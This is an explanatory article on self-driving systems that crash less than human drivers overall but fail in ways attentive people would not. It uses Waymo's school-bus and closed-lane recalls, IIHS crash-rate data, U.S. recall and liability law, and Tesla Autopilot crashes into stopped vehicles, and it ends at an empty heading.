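# AI systems that are safer than people on average but fail where people would not

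## What it means to be safer on average and still fail where people would not

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause fewer accidents than the people it replaces and still fail in situations that almost any attentive person would handle. Waymo's robotaxis are a well-documented example. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%. Yet on May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes and entered active construction zones. Waymo described these events in a filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published as *Part 573 Safety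 Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

People who ask whether such a system is defective often have different decisions in mind, and "defective" means something slightly different to a court than to a regulator. Answering the question requires some definitions first.

### Two different comparisons with people

A system is *safer on average* when it causes fewer total harms than people would if they did the same amount of the same task. This is hard to establish, partly because someone has to choose which harms to count. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, a larger gap than for crashes overall, but about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted had nobody inside to be hurt.

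The comparison also has to cover the same kind of driving. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers excluded freeways from the human figures as well. The 68% therefore applies to ordinary streets, but the cars drove into coned-off lanes on a freeway. They may also have been safer than people on freeways, but showing that would require separate figures.

A good overall crash record also does not establish that driverless cars reduce deaths. The driverless cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, but at the human rate in the same data, only about one vehicle would be expected to be in a fatal crash over that distance, so zero is weak evidence either way. Waymo's cars have driven many more miles since.

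An *inhuman failure* is an error in a situation that a competent, attentive person would almost never get wrong. Whether an error counts depends on the situation, not the outcome. Driving into a coned-off lane is an inhuman failure even if the lane turns out to be empty. A fatal collision with a child who runs out from behind a parked van may not be one, if no driver could have stopped in time. Image classifiers can also fail this way, for example by misreading a stop sign that has a few stickers on it but that any person would read correctly. The term reflects an everyday intuition. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, observed that people are imperfect drivers but manage some things "pretty reliably", such as stopping when a police officer tells them to.

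The first notion is a matter of totals, the second of single situations. Nothing prevents both from being true of one machine.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that human drivers in some country cause 1,000 deaths a year, and that machines driving the same miles would cause 300. Of those 300 deaths, 250 are of familiar kinds, such as when the car misjudges a gap in heavy rain or a pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. The other 50 are of kinds that no competent driver would cause, such as when the car drives at speed into a road crew behind a row of cones. Assume for now that human drivers cause no deaths of the second kind.

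| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Machines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 1,000 | 250 | −750 |
| Kinds no competent driver would cause | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | −700 |

The total falls by 700, but this is a net figure. In the simplest case, the 250 would have died under human driving anyway and the 50 would not. Then 750 people live who would have died, and 50 others die who would have lived, in ways that nobody died before.

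Even this probably understates how far the victims change. Machines brake and turn at different moments from people, so many of the 250 familiar deaths would also fall on people whom human drivers would have spared. If none of the same people died, the machines would save 1,000 people and kill 300 others. The net figure is 700 lives saved however much the two groups overlap. Almost any large change in how a country drives would change who dies, even without inhuman failures. The 50 differ from the other 250 in how they die, in crashes that a competent human driver would have avoided.

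It also matters who the 50 victims are. If the country has 10 million people and the risk is spread evenly, each person's yearly chance of dying this way drops from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000, and everyone is safer. But if all 50 victims are among the country's 50,000 road workers, those workers' yearly risk from this one kind of failure is 1 in 1,000, ten times the average risk from human drivers. They are much worse off, even though the total number of deaths is the same in both cases.

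Nobody can identify the people the machines saved, because their crashes never happened, while the families of the 50 know whom they lost, when and where, and which version of the software was running. This difference also shapes much of the legal and public argument.

### Competent drivers and actual drivers

Human drivers do cause some deaths of the second kind, although the example assumed they never do. People sometimes miss things that no competent person would miss. Drunk drivers run into road works, and drivers reading a text message hit cars that have been standing in plain view for some time.

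Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 human-caused deaths come from drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers making errors that a competent, attentive driver would almost never make. When the machines take over, deaths from such errors fall from 400 to 50, so the machines are better than people even at avoiding the errors that look worst in a machine. The 50 deaths still result from inhuman failures as defined above, because the standard is a competent, attentive driver rather than the actual population of drivers, which makes the word "inhuman" slightly misleading.

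Real crash data are consistent with this. Running into the back of another vehicle is often a gross error, because the vehicle ahead is about as visible as anything on the road. Teoh and colleagues found that, in rear-end crashes between two vehicles, human drivers struck the car in front 0.43 times per million miles, while Waymo did so 0.04 times, a rate 91% lower. Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 98%, but even 63% would be large. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey explained that human drivers can be impaired or drowsy, or have lapses in attention.

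Whether a system counts as safer than people thus depends a good deal on the choice of human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. They regard both comparisons as legitimate, but warn that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a deployment safe. A company that reports a 68% reduction and a critic who replies that any sober driver would have seen the cones may both be right, because they are comparing the machine with different drivers.

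There are still reasons to keep the label. A drunk driver's error has a cause that everyone understands, and the same driver would see the cones when sober. The software that drove between the cones was running as its makers had built it. Waymo attributed the error to the system wrongly prioritizing avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Such errors also repeat from car to car in a way that human lapses do not. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, and Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 systems covered by its filing had the defect. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one update can correct every copy.

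### Defects, tests and recalls

*Product liability* law requires manufacturers to pay for harm that their defective products cause. The injured person generally has to prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is not defective merely because it hurt someone, so the definition of a defect matters a great deal.

Lawyers distinguish *manufacturing defects* from *design defects*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, as when a factory misaligns the camera on one car. A design defect is in the design itself, so every correctly built copy has it. Copies of software are normally identical, so most failures of AI systems will raise questions about their design.

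Courts have two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under one, the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than its users or the public are entitled to expect. They may be entitled to expect more or less safety than one would predict from the product's statistical record.

The *risk-utility test* compares a machine with a better version of the same machine. A design is defective if a feasible change would have prevented the harm at a cost lower than its safety benefit. Many American courts require the injured person to identify that change, which lawyers call a *reasonable alternative design*.

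A system that is safer than human drivers can still fail either test. If a cheap software change would prevent 30 of the 50 deaths and cause no others, the design looks defective under the risk-utility test despite the 700 fewer deaths, because the manufacturer could have prevented those 30 as well. But if the change also made the cars brake sharply for every stray cone, causing 40 new deaths in rear-end collisions, it would do more harm than good, and this argument for a defect would fail. Under the consumer-expectations test, the system passes easily if the public is entitled to expect only fewer deaths overall, but fails if the public is also entitled to expect it to notice a row of cones.

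A *recall*, which belongs to a separate branch of law, is a manufacturer's legally regulated repair of a safety defect. For software, the repair is usually an update rather than a visit to a garage. Waymo began sending out its fix for the closed-lane problem on June 16, 2026, and had updated every affected car capable of driverless operation by June 29. A recall does not require that anyone has been injured. In the report NHTSA published, Waymo described the safety risk as an increased potential for collisions when driving at speed in a construction zone.

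### Compensation, repair and permission

Three practical decisions hide behind the question whether a system is defective.

The first decision is whether the manufacturer should compensate a person the system has injured. It concerns one past event and one victim, and product liability law governs much of it. The second is repair, where a regulator or the manufacturer decides whether a fault needs fixing, and can do so before the fault has hurt anyone. The third is permission, which means deciding whether the system should be in use at all, or on which roads and under which conditions. The total record matters most for permission, because the alternative to the machine is usually a human driver.

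The answers can differ for the same machine. In the invented example, one could consistently hold that the families of the 50 should receive compensation, that the manufacturer should have to correct the software, and that the machines should stay on the road meanwhile because withdrawing them would lead to 700 more deaths a year. A machine that caused 1,200 deaths a year, all of familiar kinds, would have a very weak case for being permitted even though it had no inhuman failures.

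Waymo's troubles on freeways show that repair, compensation and permission can be separate decisions in practice. In November 2026, after further incidents, the company filed a second recall over closed lanes. It was still working on the remedy and said that the events had involved no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The cars therefore needed repair, although there was no crash victim to compensate. Permission was up to a different authority, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had already barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called their operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV imposed the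 ban by changing Waymo's deployment permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company's service on surface streets continued.

Public argument often confuses the decision to permit a technology with the decision to repair it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS findings in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive, arguing that such technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on a viral video or an isolated incident. This is sensible advice about permission, at least where the data cover the roads in question, but it would be poor advice about repair. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May after considering the seven incursions of May 18 together with other events, and the company was surely right not to wait for data from a few million more miles.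 People make the opposite mistake just as often, when they treat a video of a car among the cones as proof that the whole fleet should be taken off the road. Such a video is good evidence that something needs fixing, but it cannot show on its own that people would be safer without the fleet.

The decisions are separate, but one can affect another. The DMV said it banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, and it stressed that one recent incursion came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The failure of an earlier fix thus became a reason to withdraw permission. The DMV will let the cars back onto freeways only when Waymo has provided enough evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations, and a low crash rate on city streets would not meet that condition.

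## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses and closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Regulators have also documented several of its failures in detail, so researchers can examine both the good average safety record of the fleet and its failures that human drivers would avoid.

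### How the IIHS researchers counted crashes

Teoh and colleagues had to do a lot of sorting to arrive at the 68% reduction, because companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. A raw count would make automated vehicles look much worse than they are. NHTSA has required companies to report automated vehicles' crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. In 2019, more than half of American crashes were never reported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries.

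The researchers began with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped incidents away from public roads, incidents with a human driving, and trivial contacts such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They decided that a person would or might have reported 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years.

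This coding is a matter of judgement, and the result depends on it. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and about 203 of those would have to count as reportable before the cars' crash rate matched people's. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the incidents they had judged too minor, across all companies, and found them in 16%. Counting 16% of Waymo's excluded incidents as reportable would still leave its crash rate about 44% below the human rate. Waymo's rate therefore appears to be lower than people's, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

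The gap varied a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

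The mix of cities explains little of the overall figure, even though Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix and people drove most of theirs elsewhere. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower.

Austin looks like an exception, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance, and one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below theirs. The IIHS data therefore include too few crashes to show whether Waymo's cars were safer than people in Austin, where most of the school-bus violations documented by schools happened. The data are also limited for some kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be less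 than half the human rate or more than three times as high.

Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, as Rivers noted. Its estimate for injury crashes was 80% around the time of the first school-bus recall, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, so the figure has barely changed as the mileage has grown. Waymo has an interest in these numbers and chose the human benchmark. The 80% and 82% figures are still close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found by another method, though that study also relied on Waymo for the driverless mileage.

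### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus and stopped briefly. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing one media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before.

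In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

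Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17. A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 violations. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children commonly get on and off buses. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service, saying it believed its recent software changes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

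The violations continued. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside passed a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. This failure differed from the one Waymo had repaired because the software had stopped the car and sent a sensible question, and the error was in the assistant's answer.

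On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's fix worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, close to three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. It kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March.

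Most incidents came after the fix, but that could be true even if the fix sharply reduced violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA's count runs through that whole period, the weekly number of violations could have fallen by 70% and most would still have come afterwards, even allowing for school holidays. The fleet also grew. The count does establish that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had declared the fault repaired. NHTSA still has to work out how many of the later incidents came from the original fault and how many, like the one on January 12, had another cause.

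### Driving into closed lanes

Something similar happened on freeways. In the filing that NHTSA published in July 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. The company restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognize closures. On May 18 the seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

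A broader update followed in June. It improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had already entered a zone. The company's Safety Board asked for more data on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

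Waymo's cars were in another eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, Rivers reported, and in three more on November 9 on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV cited the events of both days when it barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance", Paoletto reported.

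On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and because Waymo had not finished a remedy, it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. This is the only failure described here that Waymo has tied to a crash. Waymo completed an update to address it on November 6, before filing the recall.

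### Why crash rates miss these failures

Waymo has responded to criticism of these incidents by citing its crash record. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards also mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The statistic may well be right, but it has little bearing on how the cars behave around buses and cones.

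Crash rates don't capture a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without crashing. It adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count, just like a car that stopped for the bus or avoided the zone. These events show up in bus-camera footage, police citations, or the company's own monitoring, so a researcher who works only from crash reports will not see them.

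The IIHS data exclude freeways and end in December 2024, eight months before Waymo released the software that caused the first wave of school-bus violations. Researchers could not have detected either problem from those miles, even with a perfect study.

Newer data would help only a little, because the failures are rare compared with ordinary crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or 18 million miles during the nine weeks in which the faulty release was in wide use. At the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues measured, the cars would have had about 23 police-reportable crashes, while human drivers would have had about 73 over the same distance. If two of the 12 cited cars had each hit a child, Waymo's count would have risen to 25, and the reduction in crashes would have fallen only from 68% to 66%.

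A more careful version of Waymo's defense, made in its school-bus filing, is that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. If so, a Waymo car passing a school bus may be less dangerous than an impatient person doing the same. This argument has some merit, because the cars' crash record with pedestrians is good evidence that they usually brake for people they can detect.

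It does not remove the danger, though, because the rule exists partly to protect children whom an approaching driver cannot see, and cameras and lasers cannot detect them through a bus either. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA recorded that the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Perhaps no driver could have stopped in time. But a stopped school bus hides children in much the same way, and the surest protection is for the car to remain stopped. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a violation in Austin in which a driverless car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

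The two events also show that a crash count can be a poor measure of how serious an error is. The Santa Monica collision counts against Waymo in any tally of injuries, although a human driver might have failed in the same way. The car that moved off in front of a crossing student made a much worse mistake, but it did not add to the crash count.

### Would a person have made the same mistakes?

People pass stopped school buses too. The Waymo car that drove past the bus in Austin on January 12 was one of six vehicles to do so during that stop, according to the NTSB. The Waymo car initially stopped. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus, a fourth passed while the Waymo car was waiting for the remote assistant's answer, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus.

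Waymo's school-bus violations still count as inhuman failures, because a competent, attentive driver would almost never pass a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The five other drivers also broke the law, which shows how far drivers on some streets fall short of that standard. School districts put cameras on buses because of such drivers.

A simple count from the cameras can't show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more or less often than people do, because people drive so many more miles. In 2024, people drove about 17,000 miles on Austin's surface streets for every mile that Waymo's cars drove there without a driver. That ratio has fallen as Waymo has expanded, but human violations would still vastly outnumber Waymo's 19 even if its cars were many times worse. The fair measure is the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the vehicle drives past. Waymo's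 Safety Board looked at human rates of passing school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the company did not publish the comparison in its filing, so nobody outside can say whether its cars did better.

Even if Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally passed school buses at the same rate, they would do so for different reasons. A person who passes a school bus has usually not noticed it, does not know the rule or does not want to wait. The Waymo cars with the faulty software release noticed the bus and slowed or stopped for it, then drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Hardly any human driver would drive on for that reason with the stop arm still out. Fines and cameras may deter impatient drivers, but fixing this error required new software.

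The closed lanes are a clearer case of failing where people would not, since it is hard to imagine seven sober, attentive people driving between the cones on a single day. Overtaking a line of police cars on the shoulder is probably another.

Some of Waymo's failures are mistakes that human drivers also make. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), filed in May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Human drivers regularly misjudge floodwater, and some drown. Waymo still recalled the software, because a fault can need repair even if people make the same mistake.

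### What recall law counts as a defect

Under the federal National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA and provide a remedy. NHTSA can also order a recall after an investigation, and it can go to court if the manufacturer resists. Companies often call their recalls voluntary, as Waymo did with the first school-bus recall, meaning that NHTSA did not have to force them, but the law still requires companies to report the safety defects they identify.

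The statute defines a defect loosely, to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. Congress therefore did not require vehicles to be free of all risk.

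The leading case on how many failures establish a defect is *United States v. General Motors*, which the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit decided in 1975. Wheels had broken on pickup trucks, and General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a component is defective if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse by owners. "Significant" means only more than a trivial number, which depends on circumstances such as the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, and how important the component is to driving safely.

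By this standard Waymo's faults look like defects, although the numbers are small. Twelve citations among 3,067 cars is about one for every 256 cars. The filings and reports from 2026 describe at least 24 entries into construction zones or closed freeway lanes between April and November. But the threshold for a defect is lower for components that matter more to safety, and the software that drives the car is about as important as a component can be. The previous version of the software also did better around school buses, since Waymo stated that the fault appeared only with the August 2025 release.

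Software does not fit the 1975 test perfectly. Wheels fail one at a time, because one has a crack or carries too much weight, and an engineer can estimate what share will break. Every copy of Waymo's software had the same fault, but almost every trip went well because the conditions that triggered it were uncommon. A failure rate per car or per mile will therefore be tiny no matter how badly the software handles those conditions. A failure rate per encounter with a school bus or a closed lane would be more informative, but Waymo's filings do not give one.

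The absence of injuries is not much of a defense either. In 1977 the same court decided *United States v. General Motors*, which concerned carburetors that could leak fuel and set the engine on fire. The company argued that few people had been hurt. The court held that a defect creating a hazard as serious as a sudden engine fire is related to safety if some such fires are bound to occur in the future. A car driving at speed into a lane where people are working seems a comparable hazard, even if no car has hit anyone there so far.

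The best argument that Waymo's good overall record could offset a recurring fault starts from the word "unreasonable". Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what it is compared with, and an automated driving system, the software that does all of the driving, replaces a person. If that person would have passed more school buses and hit more pedestrians, the system has lowered the risk to children, and it seems odd to call the remaining risk unreasonable. The court in 1975 was considering wheels and had no reason to address a component that replaces the driver.

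This argument is not convincing as an account of recall law, which concerns the risk that a particular defect creates. A car with excellent brakes and the best crash-test scores of its year would still be recalled if its steering column sometimes came loose. Similarly, a company's success in preventing rear-end collisions has no effect on how its cars behave at a bus stop. The 1975 ruling allows comparisons only with comparable components, and the closest match for one version of a driving system is another version or a competitor's system. Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to excuse them from a recall when a defect is inconsequential to safety, but that exemption also depends on the consequences of the defect itself.

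A comparison with people on the same task is arguably more relevant. If Waymo could show that its cars passed stopped school buses a tenth as often as human drivers, that would bear on whether the risk was unreasonable. But it would probably not be enough when the company can remove most of the remaining risk with an update, since there is little reason to tolerate a danger that is easy to fix. Waymo seems to have taken this view in December 2025, when its Safety Board considered the figures for human drivers and decided on a recall anyway. Whether a good fleet record should count when an injured person sues is a separate question.

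Insisting that a fault be fixed, even when the cars are safer than people on average, usually sacrifices little safety, because the cars can stay in service while the company updates them. The freeway case is harder because Waymo has not finished a fix and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. Some of those trips will now take surface streets, and others will be made on the freeway with human drivers. The restriction could lead to more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are much safer than people on freeways apart from the closed lanes, but the IIHS data cannot show whether they are.

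## Tesla's Autopilot and stopped vehicles

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed, but a human has to watch the road and remains responsible. When a Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire truck, the software has failed to stop and the driver has failed to step in, whereas a Waymo robotaxi that drives between cones usually has nobody at the wheel to correct it. Tesla has long said that cars on Autopilot crash less often than cars that people drive unaided, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for Waymo's cars.

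### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

A radar measures how far away an object is by timing the echoes of radio waves, and measures its relative speed directly from the shift in their frequency. This works well for following traffic. If a car doing 65 mph comes up behind one doing 60, the gap closes at 5 mph, and hardly anything else on the road produces such an echo. But the gap to a stopped car closes at 65 mph, as does the gap to every road sign, guardrail and bridge ahead. A truck crossing at a right angle looks much the same, because its own motion takes it neither toward the radar nor away from it.

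Direction could help tell these objects apart, but the car radars of the 2010s measured it coarsely. If a radar cannot separate objects less than two degrees apart, at 500 feet it cannot separate objects less than about 17 feet apart, which is more than the width of a highway lane. Many were even worse at measuring height, so a sign above the road could look like a truck on it.

Harmless objects also far outnumber stopped vehicles. Suppose one in 10,000 radar echoes from stationary objects comes from a vehicle stopped in the car's lane, and the software classifies 99% of these echoes correctly. It would brake for about 100 harmless objects for every stopped vehicle. Braking hard on a highway for no reason can cause a crash, so designers made the software ignore many echoes from stationary objects unless a camera confirmed the obstacle or the radar had already tracked it while it was moving.

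Cameras present a different problem, because the software has to recognize what is in the picture. It learns from examples that show the rear of an ordinary car far more often than a fire truck parked across a lane at night with its lights flashing. Which problem matters most depends on when Tesla built the car.

| Cars built | Forward sensors | Main difficulty with stopped vehicles |
|---|---|---|
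| 2014 to October 2016 | One camera and radar | The camera software, from the supplier Mobileye, mainly recognized the rears of vehicles, and radar echoes from stationary objects were ambiguous |
| October 2016 to 2021 or 2022, depending on the model | Several cameras and radar | Tesla's own camera software had to recognize the obstacle, and the radar echoes were still ambiguous |
| Since then | Cameras only | Everything depends on recognizing the obstacle in the images |

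Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in September 2016 that the radar would detect anything dense and make the car brake, even if the cameras could not identify it. The statement appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Teslas with radar kept hitting stopped vehicles for years afterwards.

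Removing the radar did not solve the problem either. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two crashes in 2023 involving recent Model Ys, which Tesla built without radar. One car struck a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, and the other hit a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in Virginia. In both cases, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

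False alarms also cause problems. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Tesla owners filed 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months in 2021 and 2022. In November 2022, a Tesla changed lanes and stopped abruptly on San Francisco's Bay Bridge, leading to an eight-car pile-up that injured nine people. The driver blamed Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software. NHTSA eventually closed its investigation of unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

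### What NHTSA found in the crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It later dropped one crash and added six. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyzes the resulting sixteen crashes, in which Teslas on controlled-access highways struck emergency vehicles or road-maintenance trucks. In the crashes with video, the driver would have been able to see the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 760 feet at 65 mph. Automatic emergency braking intervened in only about half of the sixteen crashes, and Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact.

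Detailed logs existed for eleven of the sixteen crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine had received no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on. Tesla checked attention mainly by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass this check while looking somewhere else.

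The agency then widened its review to 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, usually because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without realizing it. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total.

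For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In most of these crashes the hazard had been in plain view for at least five seconds, so the software made errors that an attentive person would not. The drivers made the common human mistake of not paying attention. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data, they braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

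NHTSA considered the drivers' inattention together with Autopilot's design. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier among the manufacturers it compared because Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that would operate almost anywhere. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust the wheel, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems that the agency tested resumed steering by themselves. NHTSA reasoned that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable, which is consistent with the 1975 ruling on General Motors' wheels.

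Better software can make this problem worse. A driver would stay alert if the system made a serious mistake every ten miles, but when it makes one every 10,000 miles, the driver can go months without seeing one and conclude that watching is unnecessary. Robertson calls this one of the "ironies of automation", borrowing a phrase the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used in 1983. People are supposed to use their judgment in unexpected situations, but partial automation makes them slower to notice them.

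### The recall of December 2023

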